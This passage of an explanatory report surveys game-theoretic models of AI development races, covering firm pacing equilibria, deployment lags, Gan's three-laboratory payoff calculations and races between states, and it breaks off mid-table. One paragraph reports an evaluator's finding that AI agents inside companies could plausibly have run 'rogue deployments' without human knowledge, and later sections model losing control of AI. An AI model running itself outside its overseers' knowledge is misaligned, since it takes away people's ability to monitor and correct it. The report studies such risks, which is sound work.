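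The firms are then level at the threshold. Discounting reduces the value of the leader's later payoffs to 55 percent. If both firms then race, these discounted payoffs add 0.189, for a total of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 the leader would have had by racing from the start. If both pace instead, they add 0.220, for a total of 0.370. The same formulas give the rival's payoff. The table shows each firm's payoff per unit of its own initial profit.

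| Leader at first | Both firms later | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| races | race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| slows down | race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| slows down | pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |

If the leader slows down and the rival does not, the leader's payoff falls by 1.5 percent and the rival's rises by 24 percent. The slowdown also makes both firms safer, because it delays the whole race above the threshold by 0.2 units of time. In the 2013 model, a promise made by the leader alone could raise the total risk by letting a more reckless team win. That does not happen here because the two firms are equally dangerous at equal capability and the rival is already going as fast as it can.

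The leader does not need much trust in its rival to slow down. Suppose it can start racing at once if the rival catches up and does not pace. With these numbers, slowing down is then the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace.

A larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival. If the lead is more than about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever than by slowing down at once, even when the rival is sure to pace after catching up. The rival takes longer to close a larger lead, so the leader loses more in the meantime and waits longer for the benefits of joint pacing. This applies only below the upper cutoff. Above it, a leader at the threshold does better to pace, however large its lead. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

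### What favours pacing

Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of the effective hazard to 1 − g. Fudenberg and Koh show that this ratio never falls when safety advances faster, when the hazard is higher at every distance, or when firms are more patient.

A higher hazard makes racing worth less and leaves the value of pacing unchanged. When the hazard rises with distance, patience also matters, because the worst dangers of a race come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the discount rate in the example falls from 3 to 2, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, and only pacing remains. When the hazard is the same at every distance, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

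Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. Racing firms get ahead of the threshold more slowly, which makes racing less dangerous. But firms that pace can also advance faster, so there is less to gain from racing. The second effect is at least as strong as the first.

How much this helps depends on the shape of the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and α and β are still 2 and 1. Racing is then the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1, and pacing is the only one if g is above 0.55. Firms that cross the threshold face the full hazard at once, and when safety moves quickly, they gain too little from crossing to accept that hazard.

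If the hazard is proportional to distance, even very fast safety progress may not stop firms from racing. As g approaches 1, racing firms barely pull away from the threshold, so the danger of racing shrinks in step with the gain. Racing is therefore an equilibrium for every value of g if κ is at most α(r − α + β), which is 4 with these numbers. At a κ of 3, two firms could still get stuck in a race even if safety work almost kept up with them. At the example's κ of 6.4, racing stops being an equilibrium when g exceeds about 0.66.

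### The threat of renewed racing

The pacing plan does not depend on how the firms reached their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a plan based on the firms' past behavior. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and if either deviates, both race forever.

This arrangement works for a wide range of profit functions, not only the exponential one, if two conditions hold. First, the hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α, however far the firms get ahead, because otherwise a firm might prefer not to carry out the threat. Second, pacing must be worth at least as much as racing, both now and at every capability level the firms will reach later. If racing will be worth more at some future level, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each knows the other will start racing when they reach that level. Diekert's resource users face a similar difficulty when they can see the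 temptation growing.

In the middle region, then, firms could end up in the racing equilibrium, but the threat of it also deters them from racing. A firm believes that its rival would race in response because racing is the rival's best reply to racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would rather pace than carry out this threat, but firms don't need it there.

Firms that cooperate do not necessarily choose safety. If a firm's own progress raises its profits faster than discounting and a constant hazard together reduce their expected value, taking turns to race past the threshold can earn both firms more than pacing would. They accept the risk of disaster in exchange for periods in the lead. Each waits while the other races, because breaking the arrangement would lead to permanent racing.

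### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only L units of time after the firm develops it.

A firm that stops pacing can now race unseen for that long. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm leads by (1 − g)L. It keeps this lead until a disaster happens, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

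If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing in secret is worth

(1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/(m + (1 − g)β), where m = r − α + gβ + λ.

The first term covers the time before the rival reacts, and the second covers everything after. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, m is 2.4. Pacing is worth 0.4, while racing in secret is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing in secret if the lag is no more than about 0.61. In that time, a firm can build a lead of 0.3 and raise its later profits by about 36 percent.

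| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can pace without watching each other, because the harm from passing the threshold outweighs the value of any lead. Joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard. For this result, Fudenberg and Koh require only that neither firm can gain by changing its plan when the two start level. A firm that slows down alone falls behind without changing the frontier.

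Visibility, which often raised the risk in the 2013 model, makes restraint possible here.

The longest lag should not be read as a number of months. If firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit of time makes each unit 30 years long and the limit of 0.61 about 18 years. On that scale, a firm racing ahead of a rival that stood still would increase its profits by only 7 percent a year, which is implausibly slow for a leading AI company.

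Actual lags between developing a model and making it public have varied. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the abilities of its o1 model secret for ten months. It adds that companies now release models fairly quickly after testing them, largely because of competition. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes internal use lasting weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a slowdown led companies to keep models in testing longer, secret racing could become easier unless someone reported on the unreleased models.

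Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company. They mention METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But each company could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its private information, so a company with something to hide could have dropped out. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

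Commercial secrecy limits what evaluators can pass on. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. To sustain pacing, a rival needs to know how far a firm has got but not how it got there, so a conclusion without the evidence might be enough if the rival trusts the evaluator.

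The assumption that a model creates no danger before release is also doubtful. A pacing firm in this version always has an internal model that is gL above the current threshold, and relies on the threshold rising to that level by the release date. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. If models are dangerous before release, firms that pace only their releases are already past the threshold.

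### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot resume development once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from building more capable systems, not from those that already exist, and it ends when both firms have stopped. This fits a danger threshold whose location is unknown, since any advance of the frontier may cross it.

When each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a limited level of capability. That level is at least as high as a firm without a competitor would reach, and no higher than a firm would reach if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. So the firms leave some capability unexplored, as Diekert's users leave part of their reservoir untouched.

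With a constant hazard of 2.5 and the earlier values of α, β and r, each firm gets 0.333 per unit of current profit if both stop now. A firm that continues alone after its rival has stopped gets 0.286, so it prefers to stop too. If neither ever stops, each gets 0.222, while a firm that stops when its rival continues forever gets only 0.154. The firms are therefore in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Delay matters because a firm that stops first can't rely on its rival to follow until the rival has noticed.

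With these payoffs, if the time until the rival notices is random and averages more than a quarter of a unit, racing forever is an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain. If detection is faster, racing eventually stops in every equilibrium, given some further conditions on profits, but each firm would still prefer to stop second.

Faster detection can even do harm if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. A firm loses less by stopping first, because a reasonable rival soon follows. But it also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the detection delay can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, then restore it when detection becomes very fast.

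### Limits of the model

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms. If there were more, and their combined progress hurt a firm as much as a single rival's does in the model, a firm would gain from deviating under the same conditions, so the two cutoffs would not change. But pacing would require every firm to respond as the others expected, and a single firm that kept racing could take the frontier past the threshold.

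Progress in the model is also perfectly predictable. If capability came in jumps of uncertain size, firms would need a buffer. They would also find it harder to tell whether a rival had broken away or had just been lucky, so they could carry out a threat to race forever by mistake.

The top speed never changes, so a given lag always allows the same secret lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. The later a country breaks the pause, the faster it can cover the same distance, which leaves the other less time to respond.

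The most important assumption may be that safety advances at speed g whatever the firms do. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, so firms could disagree about where the threshold is and how fast it is rising. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, safety knowledge grows faster when the laboratories devote more computing power to it. A firm could then raise the threshold itself, but its rival would benefit without contributing. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued. If so, a pause in capabilities could slow the threshold's rise.

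The model is pessimistic in one respect, because its firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer conditions under which both firms always race.

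## One laboratory slows down: a calculation with three competitors

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can make its restraint depend on what the other does. Gan rules this out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by having every laboratory choose one speed at the start and keep it. A laboratory that slows down therefore can't reward rivals that follow or punish those that don't. Slowing down alone still lowers the total risk in Gan's three-laboratory example, but by only about a quarter as much as if all three slowed down.

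### The race

The race covers a takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. It chooses what part of its computing power to use for capability research, called its *research share*, and the rest goes to customers.

Computing power doubles every six months, whatever the laboratories do. A laboratory with a research share of 50 percent finishes in 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent extends the time to only 22.1 months, because research has diminishing returns and because a slower laboratory does more of its work later, when it has more computing power.

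The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64 percent. If all three laboratories have a research share of 50 percent, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months.

Each laboratory contributes a third of the total hazard when all move at the same speed, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys every laboratory's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which represents commercial leadership. A laboratory's expected payoff is

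e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B),

where H is the total cumulative hazard, r the monthly discount rate, T the time the laboratory takes to finish, and p its chance of winning the prize. Gan sets Π at 3B, so the prize makes up half of the industry's total value.

Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a laboratory that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

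### The value of a month

A delay gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to existing systems. Gan combines the two effects in the *value of a month*, V, the reduction in cumulative hazard for each month that all the laboratories delay.

At a research share of 50 percent, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through extra exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in Gan's units. If all three laboratories delayed by a month, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

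In Gan's main example, V shrinks as the laboratories slow down, because less hazard remains for safety research to remove. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative at every speed and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

### When a laboratory accepts a month's delay

Under a common rule, all the laboratories delay together and nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. A month's delay costs each laboratory r, because its stake arrives a month later, and it lowers the hazard by V. The delay is worthwhile if

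V ≥ r.

A laboratory that delays alone also loses r, but it lowers the total hazard by only V/N, where N is the number of laboratories. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. If all the laboratories were level, its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N², or 1.7 percentage points when there are three. As a fraction of what the laboratory can expect if it survives, Π/N + B, the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of total industry value. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay if

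V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or equivalently V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers, a month's delay must be worth at least 0.25 percent under a common rule and at least 8.3 percent to a racing laboratory. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own delay removes. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

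Racing laboratories settle at a research share of 50 percent, where V is 8.3 percent. A shared rule that maximises their joint payoff would slow them until V fell to 0.25 percent. The table also shows the effect of removing only one of the two incentives to race.

| | Research share | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
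| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fast race requires both incentives, the contest and the undercounting of hazard. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, three times as much weight relative to that hazard. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the undercounting is corrected first.

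With a research share of 0.06 percent, the laboratory still does some research. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than the laboratory's entire stock at the start.

More competitors make each laboratory less willing to wait. The required value of a month is 5.0 percent with two laboratories and 10.6 percent with four. With two laboratories, the research share is 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent. With four, the laboratories put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research, and the risk is 81 percent. Unlike the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, this one has no critical market size, because a laboratory's payoff after a catastrophe is zero rather than negative.

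### What one laboratory achieves

Suppose one of the three laboratories commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses.

| Research share of the laboratory that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three adopt its share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
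| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the risk would fall from 75 to 61 percent even if the rivals kept their research share at 50 percent, and their slowdown lowers it further to 57 percent. Most of the risk remains because two of the three laboratories are still advancing quickly.

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone can't increase the overall danger, as it could in the 2013 model, because all the laboratories spend the same share on safety and each one's hazard counts whether or not it wins. A careful laboratory that gives up the lead reduces its own hazard without making its rivals' work more dangerous.

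Restraint is expensive for the laboratory that tries it, however. Gan's payoff formula gives the following results, in multiples of B.

| | Risk | One laboratory's payoff | Payoff of each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three stay at 0.06% | 6% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| One returns to 50%, the others stay at 0.06% | 39% | 2.24 | 0.54 |

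The laboratory that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, and its rivals' payoffs more than double. All three would do far better under a common rule, but each would gain by breaking it if the others complied. A voluntary promise by all three to adopt the coordinated share would therefore not hold.

The slowdown in this calculation is also much larger than the one a company has made. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. In Gan's example, a three-day delay at one of three laboratories would lower the 75 percent risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

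As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland projects that continuing this practice throughout takeoff would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A four-week delay at one laboratory would lower Gan's risk estimate by about 0.6 points.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. But as long as a rival's chance of winning is below one half, an increase in that chance also makes another month of head start more valuable, because the month then adds more to its chance of winning.

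If the prize is large compared with B, the better chance of winning adds a lot to what the rival could lose, and the rival slows down. If the prize is small, the rival speeds up. For a small change by one laboratory, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is below that value. The dividing line is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A single rival therefore always slows down, while members of a larger group are more likely to speed up.

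Gan's main example, with three laboratories and a prize of 3B, lies exactly on the line, so the rivals ignore a very small slowdown, but they respond to a large one. When one laboratory almost stops, each rival's chance of winning rises from 33 to 49 percent, and the extra payoff from another month of head start falls from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. Each rival then accepts a month's delay if the delay is worth at least 7.6 percent, down from 8.3 percent, so the rivals cut their research share to 35 percent.

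If the prize were smaller than B, the two remaining laboratories would have more reason to hurry after the third had almost stopped. The total risk would still fall, as long as the underlying danger was the same as in Gan's example. Even if both rivals raised their research share to the maximum of 95 percent, the risk would be 68 percent, below the original 75 percent.

### Faster racing uses up part of the safety gains

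Suppose all three laboratories must spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. If they kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 46 percent. But safer development makes a month's delay less valuable, so they raise their research share to 75 percent, all that remains after safety, and the risk falls only to 54 percent.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of safety work produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at a research share of 50 percent would be 63 percent. The laboratories would respond by raising that share to 61 percent, which would increase the risk to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. The same limit applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety controls but lets the companies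 decide how fast to go.

Nothing cancels the gain when the pace of capability research stays fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a single laboratory that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety and still reaches each capability level on the same date as before. If the loss of service to customers is capped, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. A safety requirement therefore achieves more when it comes with a limit on the pace of capability research.

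### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the race without a speed limit. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all share the same frontier and none can get ahead, so speed no longer affects who wins the prize.

Publication also makes each laboratory take the whole hazard of its research into account. When one laboratory does more research, the shared frontier moves 1/N as far as it would if all of them made the same increase. The extra research therefore adds 1/N of the hazard and brings 1/N of the gain from finishing earlier. The 1/N cancels, so each laboratory accepts a month's delay if V ≥ r, just as under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent.

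This result holds only if laboratories publish all their findings immediately. If a laboratory delays publication, it has a head start for the length of the delay, and part of the contest returns. Private research has the same effect. Published findings would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a group that forecasts AI development, applies similar reasoning more narrowly. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power for capability research would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

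The group is less keen for American companies to publish all their research without an international agreement, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. Too much openness could also make safety work less useful, because companies might keep their best models and methods out of research they had to publish.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the inputs from a worked example in the same proposals: three companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a risk of 75 percent at full speed or 40 percent under strict regulation. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

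The 40 percent figure determines how quickly safety research reduces the danger in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project's estimate is for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk by the same amount.

There is little evidence for either effect. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that assessments of this kind would probably fail to stop dangerous models today, because nobody knows how to show convincingly that such a model is safe. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, racing laboratories would raise their research share to 95 percent, and the risk would be 89 percent.

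The contest's 7.5 percent also rests on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan sets the research share of racing laboratories at 50 percent and chooses κ to match. The outcome is very sensitive to this choice. Halving κ lowers the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent.

Better data on research shares would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. It also estimates that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's model, cutting the share from 50 to 15 percent at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by only about seven months. The two estimates use different starting points, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the cap's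 effect is.

#### A lower risk of catastrophe

Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. A racing laboratory then requires a month's delay to be worth 1.7 percent, about seven times the requirement under a common rule. In the earlier calculation, it was 33 times. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. If one laboratory slowed to the coordinated share and its rivals did not react, the risk would fall to about 18.5 percent.

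In this case, the contest explains only 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent when the full-speed risk is 75 percent.

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ produces a research share of 50 percent, because the danger is so small that the laboratories would go faster than that even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates also cover slower takeoffs, so the right figure for Gan's model should be higher.

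#### A shorter takeoff

The calculation also no longer holds if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the same total danger is then spread over fewer months and each extra month of exposure adds more danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals had research shares of 50 percent would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible.

The laboratories still race. If κ stays at 0.075, laboratories facing a nine-month takeoff choose the maximum research share of 95 percent, and the risk is 77 percent. A common rule would lower the risk to about 10 percent.

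Recent forecasts make this case more relevant. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If takeoff had not begun when they wrote, arrival before 2028 would mean a takeoff of less than 14 months.

#### Fixed research shares

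The laboratories in Gan's model cannot concentrate their slowdown in the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project notes that a constant limit on research adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but that slowing down is most valuable late in takeoff. A well-timed delay could therefore lower the risk more than a constant research share that delays the finish by the same amount.

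The model also leaves out what laboratories earn from customers during takeoff. A laboratory that cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing has more than twice as much computing power to sell. It may therefore lose less by slowing down than the payoff formula implies, at least until customers leave for better models.

A common rule for three American laboratories would not bind anyone else. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best research share in Gan's example would be 7.7 percent, and the risk would be 47 percent instead of 6 percent.

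## Races between states

No authority can impose a common rule on rival states the way a government can on the companies in its own country. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology successfully. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, these states can wait until they understand the technology better.

### Using a technology before mastering it

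Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, the states see each other's level and simultaneously decide whether to use the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state that uses a more powerful version is more likely to win, and it gets the first try if its rival uses a weaker one. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period.

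At level three, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. At level two, it can use the most powerful version it can build, which is dangerous, or a weaker version it understands better. At level one, it has only a weak and dangerous version. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

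The numbers below illustrate the model. Each state also has a 5 percent chance per period of moving up a level.

| Version | Wins | Causes a disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level one, only version | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Level two, most powerful version | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Level two, weaker version | 49% | 1% | 50% |

### The state that has fallen behind

Suppose one state is at level two and the other at level one. Let L be the trailing state's expected loss if it waits. If it uses its technology instead, it expects to lose 0.25 from a possible disaster, plus L/2 because the race goes on half the time. It therefore uses the technology if L is more than 0.5.

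When enmity is 0.3, the state behind loses only about 0.3 by waiting, so it waits. The leader uses its weaker version, and the risk that the race ends in disaster is about 2 percent. When enmity is 0.7, the state behind gambles. The leader will probably master the technology first, so the state behind would lose at least 0.54 by waiting, even if the leader waited too.

The leader responds by taking more risk itself. If it used its weaker version, it would have only an even chance of trying first. By using its most powerful version, it can win before its rival gambles. The risk of disaster rises to 35 percent, and 28 percentage points of that come from the leader's own attempts.

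If the state behind then catches up, the risk can fall to 2 percent, because both states now have a safer way to compete. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a tie was the most dangerous position.

The leader's restraint can help or harm, depending on its form. The table shows the risk at an enmity of 0.7 if the leader commits to one course for as long as it is ahead.

| Leader's choice | Risk of disaster |
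|---|---|
| Most powerful version (equilibrium) | 35% |
| Weaker version | 25% |
| Waits | 46% |

If the leader waits, its rival can keep gambling. The weaker version is nearly safe and may still end the race before one of the rival's gambles does.

A close race is not always safer. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of success, the trailing state does not use the technology until it catches up, and the risk then rises. They find similar patterns when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when more than two states compete. In all these versions of the model, states learn at a fixed speed and cannot spend more to catch up.

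Other countries might therefore make a hostile race safer by helping the state behind catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the state behind gives up one dangerous technology. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is within certain limits.

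### When safer technology raises the risk

Making a technology safer also makes states more willing to use it early. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the chance of moving up a level is 25 percent per period. Each use of the weaker version at level two carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, while the risk of using the most powerful version varies.

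| Risk of most powerful version | Leader | State behind | Both, if level | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | weaker version | waits | most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | most powerful version | uses its only version | most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | most powerful version | uses its only version | most powerful version | 6% |

When the risk of the most powerful version falls from 22 to 18 percent, two states that draw level start to use it. The leader then has more to fear from its rival catching up, so it stops waiting and tries its weaker version. At 16 percent, neither state holds back at all. Further improvements lower the overall risk, but even when the most powerful version's risk is down to 6 percent, the overall risk is still higher than it was when the technology was too dangerous to use.

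In Gan's race between laboratories, faster development cancelled up to about a third of the gain from better safety research. In this race between states, the reaction can outweigh the whole gain. The jumps are sharp partly because the model has only three levels of knowledge and a few versions to choose from.

Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are already using their most dangerous versions. A small improvement can be enough to end their restraint when enmity is low. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough, even though large risks remained. Researchers might therefore do better to share results only once the improvement is large, or to work on making a less powerful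 alternative safer.

### What rivals know about each other

In this model, states always know how advanced their rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when states lack this knowledge, disclosure can lower the risk by showing that they are far apart or raise it by showing that they are close.

The 2013 formulas for two teams show where the line falls. A leader with capability x and a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e) under secrecy and Δ/e under disclosure. Disclosure therefore makes the leader more careful if

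Δ/x > e/(1 + e).

With an enmity of 1, disclosure lowers the risk only if the lead is more than half of the leader's own capability. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2. Under secrecy, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. If disclosure shows that the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader can choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero. If it shows that the rival's capability is 1.0, the risk rises to 80 percent.

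Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a wide gap hidden by secrecy, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of one that everyone can see. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build nuclear weapons but could not hope to catch up with the nuclear powers, and accepted help with peaceful technology instead.

The space race is an example of a close and public race. The United States had given its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without provoking a race.

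These cases are weak evidence for the model. South Africa was far behind the superpowers, so its program is a poor example of a close race. The failed American launch may show haste, but it did not threaten a disaster on the scale of those in the model.

The atomic bomb shows that better information may also come too late. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American project continued to take risks even after Germany's defeat was clear.

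In an extension of the model, a state that minds a disaster less takes fewer precautions, and its more cautious rival responds by taking fewer as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do, but they assume this based on research on military casualties.

### When to pause even if the rival races

Roussel and colleagues ask when it is in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically important field. If two states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability

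P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a lead is worth.

A racing state has a safety level s of 0.85, so its victory brings a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI. A pausing state has a safety level of 1. It is slower, but it can still win. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore wins with probability

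Q = P/(P + (1 − P) · exp(B)).

A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms each state by C, which can be much larger than the value of winning.

Suppose the rival races. If it were certain to win, the state would expect

R = s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C.

Racing improves on this by PsW, because the state wins with probability P and gains W if its AI is safe. Pausing improves on it by Q(1 − R), because the state wins less often but always safely. Pausing is therefore the best response if

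Q · [(1 − s)(1 + C) + sW] ≥ PsW,

which can be rearranged as

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) · (1 − P) · (exp(B) − 1) − 1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that pauses while its rival races wins 18 percent of the time instead of 50. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points, from 42.5 to 18.2 percent, but lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, from 15 to 12.3 percent. The pause is worthwhile if C is at least 8.9, meaning that losing control is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

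A state needs much less reason to pause if its rival pauses too. The table gives the lowest C at which each state pauses. In the last two rows, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| State | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
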